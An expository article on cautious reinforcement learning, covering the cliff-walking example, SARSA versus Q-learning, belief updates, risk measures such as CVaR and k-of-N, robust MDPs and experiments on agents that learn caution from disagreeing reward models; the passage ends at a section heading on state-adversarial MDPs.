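# Cautious Learning in Sequential Decisions: Acting on Unreliable Perception Among Unpredictable Agents

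## What caution means for an agent that acts step by step

Cautious learning is the study of agents that act over many steps when they cannot fully trust their observations, their control over their own actions, or the behaviour of others around them. It belongs mostly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, a driving system, a program that plays games) learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. A standard learner tries to get the highest average reward, while a cautious learner accepts a lower average to protect against bad outcomes. Its methods come from the measurement of risk, the theory of learning in games, and robust optimisation, which is the search for decisions that hold up when their assumptions are wrong.

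Errors are harder to contain in a sequence of decisions than in a single one, because a mistake changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) note in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* that the failure of a few components can destabilise a whole power grid or traffic network.

### One agent and a cliff

The standard model of one agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state, and the reward function assigns a number to that step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The model also assumes that the probabilities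 and rewards stay the same over time. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) points out that this assumption fails as soon as other learners are present.

Most of what follows uses a small textbook example. The version in *Cliff Walking*, from the Gymnasium software library of practice environments, is a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. It can move up, down, left or right. Every move earns −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The agent never stays on the cliff and the episode ends at the goal, which leaves 37 states from which the agent can move.

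A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action, or a probability for each action, from what it observes. "Go up once, then right until above the goal, then down" is a policy. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards are sometimes discounted by a factor γ, which makes the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. If γ is 0.9, a loss of 100 delayed by ten steps counts as about 35, so heavy discounting by itself makes an agent give little weight to distant harm. The cliff task normally has no discounting (γ = 1).

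The policy just described takes 13 moves, one up, eleven across and one down, for a return of −13. A route along the top row takes three up, eleven across and three down, 17 in all. If every move goes where the agent sends it, the edge is better and the detour wastes four moves. Now suppose that on each move along the edge something pushes the agent downwards with probability p. It makes ten such exposed moves, one from each cell above the cliff, and so it should expect to lose about

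10 × p × 100 = 1000p

to falls. The detour costs 4. The top row therefore beats the edge once p exceeds 0.4%, or one push in 250 moves. A fall also sends the agent back to the start, and counting the moves it must then repeat lowers the break-even point a little, to about 0.37%. There is a compromise too: the row in between takes 15 moves, a single push from it does no great harm, and it beats the edge from about 0.2%.

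### Learning the values: Q-learning and SARSA

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to learn from experience. Many methods store an action value, or Q-value, for each pair of state and action. Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. In the edge cell five moves from the goal, moving right has a Q-value of −5, while stepping down has a Q-value of −113, made up of −100 for the fall and −13 for the new journey.

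Q-learning and SARSA both correct these estimates after every step. When the agent has taken action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, Q-learning applies

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

and SARSA applies

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α sets how far one step of experience moves the estimate towards the target, r + γ(...). In Q-learning the target contains the value of the best action b available in s′, whether or not the agent takes it, while in SARSA it contains the value of a′, the action the agent takes next. (SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action.) Researchers call SARSA on-policy because it evaluates the policy the agent is following, and they call Q-learning off-policy.

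The difference matters because a learning agent must explore. A common scheme, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the one that looks best. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent steps down by accident on 2.5% of its moves, six times the break-even rate.

The effect shows up in a single update. Suppose the agent moves right into the edge cell with five moves to go. The Q-learning target is −1 − 5 = −6, however often the agent takes random actions. In SARSA, the next action is "right" 92.5% of the time (worth −5), "up" or "left" 2.5% each (worth −7) and "down" 2.5% (worth −113). These values average −7.8, so the average target is −8.8. The penalty is larger for cells further back along the edge, because each cell's lower value reduces the value of the cell before it. One row further up, a random step down lowers the return very little, so SARSA settles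 on a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning finds the shortest path, along the edge, but its agent keeps falling off while exploring and therefore earns less reward per episode during training than the SARSA agent.

SARSA's detour depends only on ε, and if the designer gradually reduces exploration to zero, SARSA ends up on the edge as well, so it is not a general method for caution. Pushes that occur during training affect what both rules learn, because they change which states follow. If pushes begin only after training, a SARSA agent may still survive them, but only because the detour it learned in response to its own exploration happens to help. A designer who expects such pushes can include their probability directly in the target.

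### States the agent cannot see

An MDP agent knows which cell it occupies, but an agent with real sensors rarely does. Sutton and Barto's *Partial Observability* defines a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) as an MDP plus a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after an action leads to a state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought methods for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence.

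The agent in a POMDP keeps a belief b, a probability for every state. After action a and observation o it computes the new belief in each state s′ as

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s), divided by P(o | a, b).

The agent updates its belief by working out where its action has probably led, weighting each possibility by how well it explains the observation, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The usual illustration has two doors with a tiger behind one of them. In the version in *POMDP Tutorial*, listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. An agent that starts at 50–50 and hears the tiger on the left then assigns an 85% probability to the tiger being there. A second report of "left" raises this to 97%, and a report of "right" instead returns it to 50%.

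This is already a form of caution, since the agent can keep listening until it is sure enough to open a door. But the calculation depends on the 85% figure being accurate. If the true figure were 60%, two reports of "left" would justify a belief of only 69%, and an agent that still assumed 85% would open the other door far too confidently. If the reports were controlled by someone who wanted the agent to open the wrong door, they would not justify any belief.

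### Other agents who choose for themselves

An MDP can represent other agents only as part of the environment. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this view solipsistic and proposed Markov games as a more general framework. A Markov game has states and transitions like an MDP, but several agents act at once, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward. For example, when two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor, whether "forward" is a good action for one depends on what the other does.

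A best response is the strategy that earns the most against the other players' given strategies. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third, and neither can gain by changing alone. (Littman's paper also includes a simple two-player game in which the optimal policy is probabilistic.) The equilibrium strategy guarantees an average result of zero against any opponent, which game theorists call the security level. Always playing paper earns more against the rock player, but it loses every round to an opponent who predicts it and plays scissors.

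An equilibrium can be bad for every player, and knowing a game's equilibria may not be enough to predict what the players will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the equilibrium, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A game can also have several equilibria. Everyone driving on the left is one and everyone driving on the right is another, and a driver who follows one convention while everyone else follows the other risks a head-on collision.

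If the other players keep to fixed policies, even random ones, an agent can average over their behaviour and treat the problem as an ordinary MDP, but if they are learning too, its best response changes while it is still working it out. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues illustrate the designer's choices with a predator hunting a prey that can switch strategies. The designer can have the predator assume the worst, prepare for a whole class of prey, or expect the prey to be modelling it in turn.

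Regret measures how well an agent copes without settling such questions first. It is the amount by which the best fixed choice would, in hindsight, have beaten the choices the agent made:

regret = max_j Σ_t g_j(t) − Σ_t g_i(t)(t),

where g_j(t) is what option j pays in round t and i(t) is the option the agent picked. If one slot machine would have paid 60 coins over a hundred pulls, another 45, and the agent collected 52 by switching between them, its regret is 8. When each machine pays at random from a fixed distribution, the comparison usually runs on the average payoffs instead: 20 pulls of a machine whose average is 0.15 coins worse make a regret of 3.

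*Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025) explains that if all players in a game keep their regret low, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action, a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. However, when an opponent adapts to the agent's play, the best action can change from step to step, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report that the standard definition of regret is then no longer adequate.

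### What can go wrong

Trouble can enter at several points in this machinery. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write the robust version of the problem as

max over π of min over U of J(π, U),

where J is the expected return and U is whatever the designer distrusts, limited to a stated set of possibilities. The agent looks for the policy π with the best result under the worst such U.

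When observations are wrong, the agent acts on a false state, but what happens next depends on the true one. A car whose camera image is wrong may brake on a clear road or fail to brake for an obstacle.

An agent can see correctly and choose well but have its action overridden by a different one, because a motor has failed or an intruder has taken the controls. The careful choice then depends on how the override works. In the slippery cliff grid in EnvPool's *Toy Text*, each move is equally likely to go in the intended direction or in either of the two directions perpendicular to it. An agent on the cliff's edge that aims right falls one time in three. If it aims up, away from the cliff, it cannot fall, and its slips move it sideways.

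Other agents can also behave unexpectedly because they are hostile, incompetent or still learning. Finally, even if nothing is faulty, the agent can meet a situation unlike any in its training. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time, where current learning methods do not lead the car to slow down even though the road is more slippery and looks different.

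Errors in observation or action may be random or come from an adversary, a real or imagined opponent who picks the worst error within stated limits. Klima and colleagues trained agents on the cliff grid with a random action on 10% of steps, and separately with an adversarial action, the one with the lowest Q-value, on 10% of steps. Ignoring the agent's own exploration, a random action points off the edge one time in four, so the agent has a 78% chance of making its ten exposed moves without being pushed over the cliff. The adversary always chooses the cliff, which lowers the chance to 35%. Measured returns were highest on the fault-free grid, lower with random actions, and lowest with adversarial ones.

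Xu and colleagues observe that designers often assume an adversary even when they fear only ordinary faults, because training against the worst case also covers milder ones. But this assumption can make an agent too cautious. In the cliff example, if faults are random, the top row is better than the edge only when more than about 1.6% of moves go wrong. An agent that assumes an adversary switches to the top row at 0.4%, so it takes an unnecessary detour at fault rates between the two.

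Uncertainty can also be divided into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains even when the agent knows exactly how the world works, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing how it works. Mohammedalamen and colleagues use the example of a die, where uncertainty about the number it will show is aleatoric and uncertainty about whether it is loaded is epistemic. A few thousand rolls would show whether the die is loaded, but the next roll would still be uncertain.

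Their main experiment shows why an agent in an unfamiliar situation should consider epistemic uncertainty. An agent saw 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For each image, it could name the digit, for a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not, or ask for help, for a guaranteed 0.25. Asking is therefore better whenever the agent's best guess has less than a 25% chance of being correct. When the images were then switched to pictures of clothing, an agent that relied on a single neural network's estimate of the rewards asked for help less than 2% of the time. Protection against chance outcomes would not have changed this, because the same answer to the same image always earns the same reward.

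A large collection of networks trained separately on the same digits did help. They agreed on familiar images and disagreed on strange ones. The most cautious agent repeatedly drew 20 of them and improved its policy against whichever predicted the worst result. When each image was a separate decision, this agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of a set of letters, but only 2% of new digits. The letters on which it guessed were mostly those that look like digits. When a single calculation covered all the clothing images, it asked for help on only 29% of them, because the worst network was then the worst on average rather than the worst for each image. The method also depends on the networks disagreeing about strange images, since the agent would repeat any confident mistake they all made.

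A designer can respond to these problems by changing the agent's objective, its learning rule, or its strategy towards other agents. The objective could change, for instance, from the average return to a risk measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight. A learning rule with a different target changes the agent's path along the cliff. The designer has to decide how to make each change and what to give up for it. On the grid, the safer route takes four more moves than the short one, an increase of almost a third, on every trip, whether or not anything pushes the agent.

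## Deciding how much weight bad outcomes get

A designer can first change the objective, which condenses each policy's range of possible returns into one number that the agent uses to rank policies. Two options are enough to compare the common objectives. Option A always gives a return of 5, while option B gives a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

### From the average to the worst case

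The expected return weights each outcome by its probability, so B is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 and an ordinary learner chooses B. Under the worst-case objective, B is worth −20, so the agent chooses A. It would still choose A if the loss had a probability of one in a million, because the worst case does not depend on probabilities.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It is the average return over the worst given fraction f of outcomes. The worst fifth of B's outcomes consists of all the losses, which make up a tenth, and an equal amount of wins, so B's CVaR at f = 0.2 is −5. For any f of at least 0.1,

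CVaR_f(B) = [0.1 × (−20) + (f − 0.1) × 10] / f = 10 − 3/f.

At f = 1, the CVaR is the mean, 7. It equals 5 at f = 0.6, so an agent with any smaller f chooses A. When f is 0.1 or less, the tail contains only losses and the CVaR is −20.

A percentile, which financiers call value at risk, is the highest return that the agent can count on with a chosen probability. Unlike CVaR, it can ignore the size of rare losses. For B it is 10 at any probability up to 90%, whether the possible loss is 20 or 20,000. The percentile of a combination can also be lower than the sum of the separate percentiles. At 90%, it is 10 for one B but −10 for two independent Bs together, because the chance of winning both is only 81%. The CVaR of a combination is never lower than the sum of the separate CVaRs. As Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) point out for uncertain models, CVaR is also a lower bound on the matching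 percentile that takes account of the size of the losses.

Entropic risk uses an exponential to magnify low returns:

−(1/β) ln E[e^(−βZ)],

where Z is the return and β sets the caution. As β approaches zero the value approaches the mean, and as β grows it approaches the worst case. B falls below 5 when β passes about 0.037. The right β depends on the units of reward. An agent with β = 0.01 prefers B, but if both options paid ten times as much, the same agent would value B at about −6.8 and A at 50. A CVaR agent would make the same choice at either scale.

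*Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012) introduced the k-of-N measure for agents that do not know which world they are in. The designer draws N possible versions of the world at random, ranks them by how well the policy does in each, and averages the policy's results in the k worst. Suppose B always yields 10 in nine versions out of ten and always yields −20 in the other. A 1-of-N agent values B at 10 if all N draws are good and at −20 otherwise, for an average of 30 × 0.9^N − 20.

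| Objective | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 7 | B |
| CVaR, worst 80% | 6.25 | B |
| CVaR, worst 20% | −5 | A |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 6.56 | B |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | −0.68 | A |
| 1-of-2 | 4.3 | A |
| 1-of-5 | −2.29 | A |
| 10-of-50 | −4.96 | A |
| Worst case | −20 | A |

The 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 measures both use the worst fifth of the draws, but they value B differently. Five draws miss the bad version 59% of the time, while fifty draws almost always include about five bad ones. As N grows with k/N fixed, the measure approaches CVaR at the fraction k/N. The designer has to test how cautious the agent should be, because none of these formulas determines it.

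### An adversary with a budget

CVaR has a second definition that uses no tail at all. Imagine an adversary who may multiply the probability of each outcome by a factor w, subject to a limit of 1/f on every factor and the requirement that the new probabilities still add up to one. Then

CVaR_f(Z) = min over w of E[wZ], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/f and E[w] = 1.

At f = 0.2 the adversary may multiply any probability by up to five. It raises the chance of B's loss from 0.1 to 0.5, so the mean becomes 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, as before. At f = 0.6 the largest factor is 1.67, so the loss has a probability of one sixth and B's mean is 5. An agent that is risk-averse at 60% therefore makes the same choice as one that wants the best average but suspects that its probabilities could be too low by a factor of 1.67. A designer may find it easier to estimate how wrong the probabilities could be than to decide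 how much the worst 60% of outcomes should matter.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this equivalence to sequences of decisions. At every step, an adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors whose product along any path may not exceed 1/f. If the limit is five, it can multiply one transition on a path by five and leave the others unchanged, or multiply two of them by about 2.24 each. The expected return against the most damaging such adversary equals the CVaR of the original return.

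An adversary that can only multiply probabilities cannot raise a probability of zero. If a model assigns zero probability to motor failure, CVaR at any positive fraction gives no protection against it. The equivalence covers misjudged probabilities, but the designer still has to put every relevant event into the model.

### Worst cases in every state

A robust MDP uses a set of models instead of probabilities over models. The designer specifies the transition functions and rewards that seem possible, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over this set. The shape of the set determines whether the problem is tractable.

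The usual assumption is that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, so that a bad choice in one place does not restrict it elsewhere. Researchers call such a set rectangular. The agent can then calculate backwards from the end of the task, as in an ordinary MDP, with an extra minimum at each step:

V(s) = max_a min_p [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′)],

where p ranges over the transition probabilities that the set allows for that state and action. If the choices are linked, this method fails, because the worst p in one state depends on what the adversary has done in others. Chow and colleagues note that robust MDPs without the rectangular assumption are NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time as they grow.

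The rectangularity assumption makes the problem solvable, but it also makes the agent too pessimistic. In the cliff grid, suppose the designer knows that one of the ten exposed cells has a gust that pushes the agent off 1% of the time, but does not know which. The edge route then has an expected loss of about 1 from falls, while even the shorter detour loses 2 from extra moves. A rectangular set cannot limit the gust to one cell. It allows a 1% gust in each cell separately, so the worst case has ten gusts and an expected loss of about 10. The agent therefore takes a detour, even though the edge route is better in every world the designer considers possible.

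Chen and Bowling also report the criticism that a robust MDP does not account for how likely the worst model in the set is. One remedy balances the worst case against the result under a best-guess model, but leaves out the models in between. Another limits the number of states in which the adversary may deviate. This fits the single gust, and the problem remains solvable in the case Mannor and colleagues studied.

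### Plans that the agent abandons

Unlike an agent that maximises its average return, a CVaR agent can have a reason to change a good plan even when it learns nothing unexpected. Suppose an agent using CVaR at 20% enters a lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 pays nothing and sends the agent to the choice between A and B. Before the draw, the worst fifth of its outcomes is the unlucky branch, so the CVaR of a plan is the average return within that branch. That average is 7 with B and 5 with A, so the agent plans to take B.

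Then the agent loses the lottery and applies its 20% rule to what lies ahead. The worst fifth of B's outcomes averages −5, so the agent takes A instead. Its original plan already accounted for losing the lottery, and it has learned nothing new about either option. Measured from the start, the switch lowers its CVaR from 7 to 5. This is called time inconsistency. A designer who computes a CVaR plan cannot assume that the agent will follow it if the agent recalculates along the way.

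An agent can avoid the problem by updating its level of caution, f, as it acts. After each step, it multiplies f by the factor the imagined adversary applied to the probability of the transition that occurred. In the lottery, the adversary multiplies the probability of the unlucky branch by five, so f rises from 0.2 to 1 on that branch. An agent with f = 1 maximises the average, so it keeps to B. Chow and colleagues treat f as an extra part of the state. Because f can take any value up to 1, they compute results for a limited number of levels and interpolate between them. The update is exact for evaluating a fixed plan, but using it to search for the best plan requires a further argument.

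Other methods record the reward collected so far. They rely on yet another way to write CVaR,

CVaR_f(Z) = max over c of {c − E[max(c − Z, 0)] / f},

in which only returns below a threshold c incur a penalty. For B the best threshold is 10 when f is above 0.1, and the formula gives 10 − 0.1 × 30/f, as before. An agent with a fixed c needs to know how much it has earned already, because that determines whether a further loss would take it below the threshold.

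A simpler fix is to apply CVaR afresh at each step and plan for that from the beginning. The agent then never departs from its plan, but Chow and colleagues cite Osogami's result that a nested rule of this kind is equivalent to a rectangular robust MDP, and it is just as pessimistic. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B a hundred times, with a fresh draw each time. B's total averages 700, and its CVaR at 20% is about 570, which beats the 500 from A because wins and losses partly cancel out. Under the nested rule, each B is worth −5 and all hundred are worth −500.

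Entropic risk, without discounting, also gives plans that an agent will keep, because earlier outcomes multiply every remaining option's exponential by the same factor, which drops out of the comparison. It has the same difficulty with repetition. A hundred independent Bs are worth a hundred times one B, so an agent with β = 0.1 refuses B no matter how many it is offered. A designer who wants to protect the total from the start of the task needs CVaR with the level carried along. If the aim is instead to make each stretch safe in itself, the nested rule's drawback is acceptable.

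### Doubt about the model

The hundred draws were independent. If B instead either always paid 10 or always paid −20, with the same probabilities as before, and the agent had to commit in advance, a hundred plays would return 1,000 or −2,000. The CVaR at 20% would then be −500 instead of 570. Repetition averages out random variation when the model is known, but it multiplies the loss when the agent has the wrong model. An objective for an unfamiliar situation therefore has to weight possible models, as the k-of-N measure does.

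Chen and Bowling arrived at the k-of-N measure by asking which objectives a computer can optimise. They considered every way of spreading weight over the models, ranked from worst to best for a given policy. Optimising a single percentile is NP-hard in general. An efficient approximation exists when the weight never increases from worse to better models, provided that it also meets some smoothness conditions and, if transitions are uncertain, that the number of steps is fixed. The average, CVaR and k-of-N all have weights that never increase. A percentile above zero does not, because it gives no weight to the models worse than the one it selects. The 1-of-N measure gives the model at quantile x from the worst a weight of N(1 − x)^(N−1). For 1-of-5, the weight falls gradually and about a third of it lies outside the worst fifth of models, while CVaR at 20% puts all its weight within that fifth.

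Chen and Bowling tested the measure on a small model of diabetes care, with nine states (combinations of blood glucose and meal size), three insulin doses and three decisions a day. Patients differed in their sensitivity to insulin, and the rewards and transitions were not known exactly. They computed policies for 1-of-1, 1-of-5 and 10-of-50, and a fourth that was optimal for the average patient model, then tried each on more than 10,000 simulated patients. The policy for the average model did worse than 1-of-1 almost everywhere, even though 1-of-1 is not cautious. Returns do not change in proportion to the transition probabilities, so the best policy for an average model may not have the best average return across the individual models. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than 1-of-5 on the worst fifth of patients and worse on the rest, as expected from the sharper cut-off in its weights.

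To find these policies, Chen and Bowling turned the measure into a game. Chance draws N models, and an adversary picks the k that are worst for the agent's policy. Chance then selects one of those k, and the agent acts in it without knowing which it is. The game is zero-sum, so the agent's Nash equilibrium strategy is the best policy under the k-of-N measure. Programs that solve games with hidden information, such as poker, can find this strategy.

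### Learning by regret

The simplest such program is regret matching. For each action, the agent keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the agent's policy did. It then plays each action with a probability proportional to that action's total, treating negative totals as zero.

Suppose an agent uses the 1-of-5 measure to choose between A and B. Its totals are 3 for A and 1 for B, so it plays A with probability 75% and B with 25%. It draws five models, and B pays 10 in all of them. The policy earns 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.25 in each. A would have earned 1.25 less and B 3.75 more, so the totals become 1.75 and 4.75, and the agent now plays B 73% of the time. In the next round, B pays −20 in one of the five models. Only this model counts, because it is the worst for the current policy. The policy's value there is about −13.3, so A's total rises by 18.3 to 20,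 B's falls by 6.7 to −2, and the agent plays only A. Later rounds without a bad model push it back towards B by at most 5 each, but 41% of rounds contain a bad model, so in the long run the agent favours A.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) extends this to many decisions in a row by running a separate copy of regret matching at every decision point. At each point, it assumes the agent played to get there and calculates what each action would earn if the agent took it and then followed its current policy. An action's counterfactual regret is that amount minus the value of the current policy at that point. The program then updates the policy at every point and repeats the calculation. The sum of these local regrets limits the regret of the whole strategy, so a learner can improve the whole plan by improving each decision separately. When two such learners play each other in a game where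 one side's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. In the k-of-N game, the adversary has too many possible draws to learn about, so Chen and Bowling let it pick the k worst models directly each time.

If only the rewards are uncertain, the calculation becomes simpler. Mohammedalamen and colleagues, whose digit experiment has already shown what epistemic uncertainty adds, proved for the 2025 journal version of *Learning to Be Cautious* that each state can serve as one decision point, even in a task without a fixed end. The regret of an action is then its Q-value minus the value of the current policy in that state. With probability at least 1 − p, the best of the T policies that the program produces comes within ε of the best possible one under the k-of-N measure, where

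ε = C / ((1 − γ)T) + 4U √(2 ln(1/p) / T).

Here U is the largest absolute value a reward can have, and C is an upper bound on the total regret in any one state. For regret matching with n actions, Mohammedalamen and colleagues give C = 2U√(nT), so both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√T. They scale returns by 1 − γ to make them comparable with single rewards.

This guarantee is weak for the number of rounds used in the experiments. The digit task has 11 actions, rewards of at most 1 and no future rewards to discount. After 100 rounds, with p = 0.05, the bound is about 0.66 + 0.98 = 1.64, which exceeds the whole range of the rewards. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take more than 100,000 rounds. The theorem also applies to the best policy in the sequence, or one picked at random, while the experiments use the last. Better evidence that the program had converged is that the policy's value levelled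 off quickly and varied little between runs.

### Caution without a list of dangers

The usual way to make an agent careful is to tell it which states or actions are safe. Mohammedalamen and colleagues wanted an agent to work this out from ordinary rewards. The agent trains in one world and then acts in a new one, where it receives no rewards and stops learning.

The program first trains 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward of each action. All of them train on the same examples, but in different orders and from different random starting settings. Their predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs, so together they give a rough belief about what the rewards might be. In each round, the program takes N of the networks, evaluates its current policy under each, averages the reward predictions of the k networks that give the lowest values, and updates the policy by regret matching. A hundred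 rounds of 1-of-20 use each network once.

The first task is the digit experiment described earlier, in which asking for help earns a sure 0.25. The agent that asked for help on 89% of single clothing images used the 1-of-20 measure. An ordinary learner rarely asked about letters either, at about 1%. When one calculation covered all the letters, the cautious policies asked on only 3% to 6% of them. According to the article, its most cautious policies asked less than 2% of the time on familiar digits, but its appendix gives 2.83% for 1-of-20 on single images, with 96.9% named correctly. When the reward for asking was raised to 0.5, the 1-of-20 agent asked more often, on 7.6% of familiar digits.

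A program that detects strange images could have solved this task by asking for help whenever it found one. The second task doesn't offer that option. It has ten actions, numbered 0 to 9, and action i gives a reward of i + 1 if the digit is i and −(i + 2)/9 if not. The loss for a wrong guess therefore rises from 0.22 for action 0 to 1.22 for action 9. For someone guessing blindly, every action has the same average reward, −0.1, so only the size of the possible loss favours the low numbers. On images of clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents chose lower numbers than the ordinary learner. The difference was smaller for letters when one calculation covered them all, probably because many letters look like digits.

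In the third task, help is available only some of the time, and a signal tells the agent when. Asking adds 0.05 to the agent's reward when the signal is on and subtracts 1.22 when it is off. On new images, the cautious agents asked far more often than the ordinary learner when help was available. When it was not, they never asked and chose low-numbered actions instead. They had therefore learned which action was careful in each situation. But caution reduced accuracy on familiar digits more here than in the first task. Treating each image separately, 1-of-20 named 84% of them correctly when help was available, compared with 99% for a policy that used the average of its ten networks. Without help, it named 89% correctly and mislabeled the other 11%, even though the networks had learned these digits well.

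Mohammedalamen and colleagues also varied the amount of training data in the first task and added a little noise to the rewards. The agent trained on 1% of the digits, about 600 images, had the most reason to be careful, but making it more pessimistic did not make it ask for help more often on new images. Its networks had not seen enough data to learn that asking for help always gives about the same reward, so that reward seemed as uncertain as the rewards for the other actions. With 10% of the digits, pessimism had a stronger effect than with the full set.

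The last task needs planning. A car drives up a two-lane road at a speed from 0 to 3 and sees two spaces ahead, so at top speed it can move farther than it sees. It earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space off the road, and loses twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appear only beside the road. When obstacles later appeared on the road, the ordinary learner kept driving at nearly full speed, as it had in training. With more cautious settings, the car drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalized the penalty for collisions beside the road to collisions on it, and averaging the worst predictions made the policy depend on those networks.

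### How far the result reaches

These tasks support the claim that an agent can find careful actions that nobody labelled as careful, but only in small worlds where the agent knows everything except the rewards. In the driving task, it knows exactly how the car moves and where obstacles may appear, and is uncertain only about the penalty for a collision. The tasks therefore cover only part of the problem in the paper's example of a car that meets snow. A collection of reward models might detect the road's changed appearance, but the longer braking distance is a change in the transitions, which the agent in these tasks already knows.

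Uncertain transitions are harder because the agent's history helps predict what happens next. If a car has slipped twice, the agent should expect it to slip again, so the best action depends on the whole history. In Chen and Bowling's diabetes model, uncertain rewards alone require a decision for each of 27 combinations of state and time. Uncertain transitions require one for each of 6,813 possible histories, and with ten decisions instead of three there would be about 71 trillion histories. This growth may be acceptable in medicine, where some treatment problems have only two or three stages, but it rules the method out for driving.

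For this harder case, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) starts from a belief over possible transition functions and maximises the CVaR of the return, which accounts for both uncertainty about the model and randomness within it. The paper proves that this CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary who can distort both the initial belief and the later transitions, with a single limit of 1/f on the combined distortion along any history. A designer therefore does not have to set separate levels of caution for the two sources of risk. This is the right quantity to maximise, but it is still a sum over complete histories, so using it does not reduce their number.

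The program also stores a separate entry for every state and evaluates its policy exactly under each sampled reward model, which is impossible when the states are, for example, all the images a camera could produce. Research on games suggests replacing the table with a neural network. In *Model-free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning* (2020), a network predicts a value for every action at a decision point. The algorithm then subtracts a common baseline from these values and applies regret matching to get the next strategy. Multiplying all the regrets by the same number leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so the network does not have to reproduce totals that grow with every round. A cautious agent built this way would also need an approximate way to find its k worst reward models, and errors in that search would change which models the policy guards against.

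The method would still depend on what the networks disagree about, even with more computing power. An earlier draft by Mohammedalamen and colleagues explained why the networks agree about the help button. If training favours small weights, each network learns to ignore the image for that action and output the constant 0.25, while its predictions for the other actions still depend on the image. The journal version lists no explicit penalty on large weights for the digit networks, so the preference has to come from elsewhere in the training, and other ways of training may not produce it. Similarly, the car slowed down only because it had collisions beside the road during training. Without them, the networks would have had no penalty to carry over.

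The experiments mainly compare the method with ordinary learners and with less pessimistic settings of itself, so they do not show whether another way of representing uncertainty would do better. They do suggest that it matters what the agent is uncertain about. Ying and colleagues optimised CVaR over chance outcomes in a single training environment and then disturbed that environment; Mohammedalamen and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the agents gained little caution from this training. They also warn that someone who manipulates an agent's uncertainty could make it far too conservative. Someone who can alter the images could instead make the agent too bold, by changing how a strange scene looks so that all its networks agree.

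## Training an agent whose observations may be wrong

The objectives in the previous section change how an agent ranks its policies, but they rely on the agent seeing its true state. Suppose the sensor that reports the agent's column on the cliff grid may be off by one. The agent walks along the edge, and one column before the goal the sensor reports that the agent is above the goal, so it steps down and falls. If this happens on every attempt, each attempt incurs a penalty of 111 and the agent never reaches the goal. The route along the top row, which protected the agent from pushes, also fails, because the agent turns down one column too early and keeps going down until it reaches the cliff.

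### Known probabilities or a known limit

A designer who knows how often each false reading occurs can use the belief calculation of a POMDP. If the column sensor is wrong on 1% of steps, equally often to the left and to the right, the agent on the edge falls on about one trip in 200. This lowers the average return by about 0.55 per trip, less than one extra move would, so the agent should accept the risk.

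Often the designer knows only how large an error can be. The designer then models the errors with a perturbation set, B(s), which contains every observation that may appear when the true state is s. For sensor readings, the set usually allows each reading to change by at most ε. For images, researchers often set ε to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, a change too small for a person to notice.

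The set doesn't specify how often errors occur, so the agent has to prepare for one at every step. This is appropriate when an attacker has access to the sensor, but too cautious when the sensor is merely noisy, just as assuming an adversary is too cautious when faults are random.

### The state-adversarial MDP

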